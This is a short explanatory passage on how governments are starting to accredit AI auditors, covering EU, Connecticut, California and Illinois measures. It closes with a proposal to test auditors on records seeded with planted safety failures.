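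Governments are starting to decide who counts as a qualified assessor. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the subject. Connecticut has created a pilot programme that can select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against the state's standards.

California enacted two laws in September 2026, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 lets organisations earn an official designation by showing they have expertise, independence and documented methods. The final version of SB 813 doesn't require any AI company to hire a designated organisation. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so the first audits there may take place before California's register is complete.

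A register makes it easier to find auditors and to see who has left the profession, but it can't by itself show whether an auditor is competent. A state could find that many of its auditors are honest and independent but unable to recognise a dangerous model. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing auditors the way forensic laboratories test their staff, with simulated cases, sometimes without telling them which cases are real.

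California could do the same with AI auditors by giving each one a set of test records in which experts had planted 20 safety failures and some harmless oddities. If one auditor found 18 of the failures and another found nine, the state could publish both results in the register, and a company that chose the second auditor would have to explain why.
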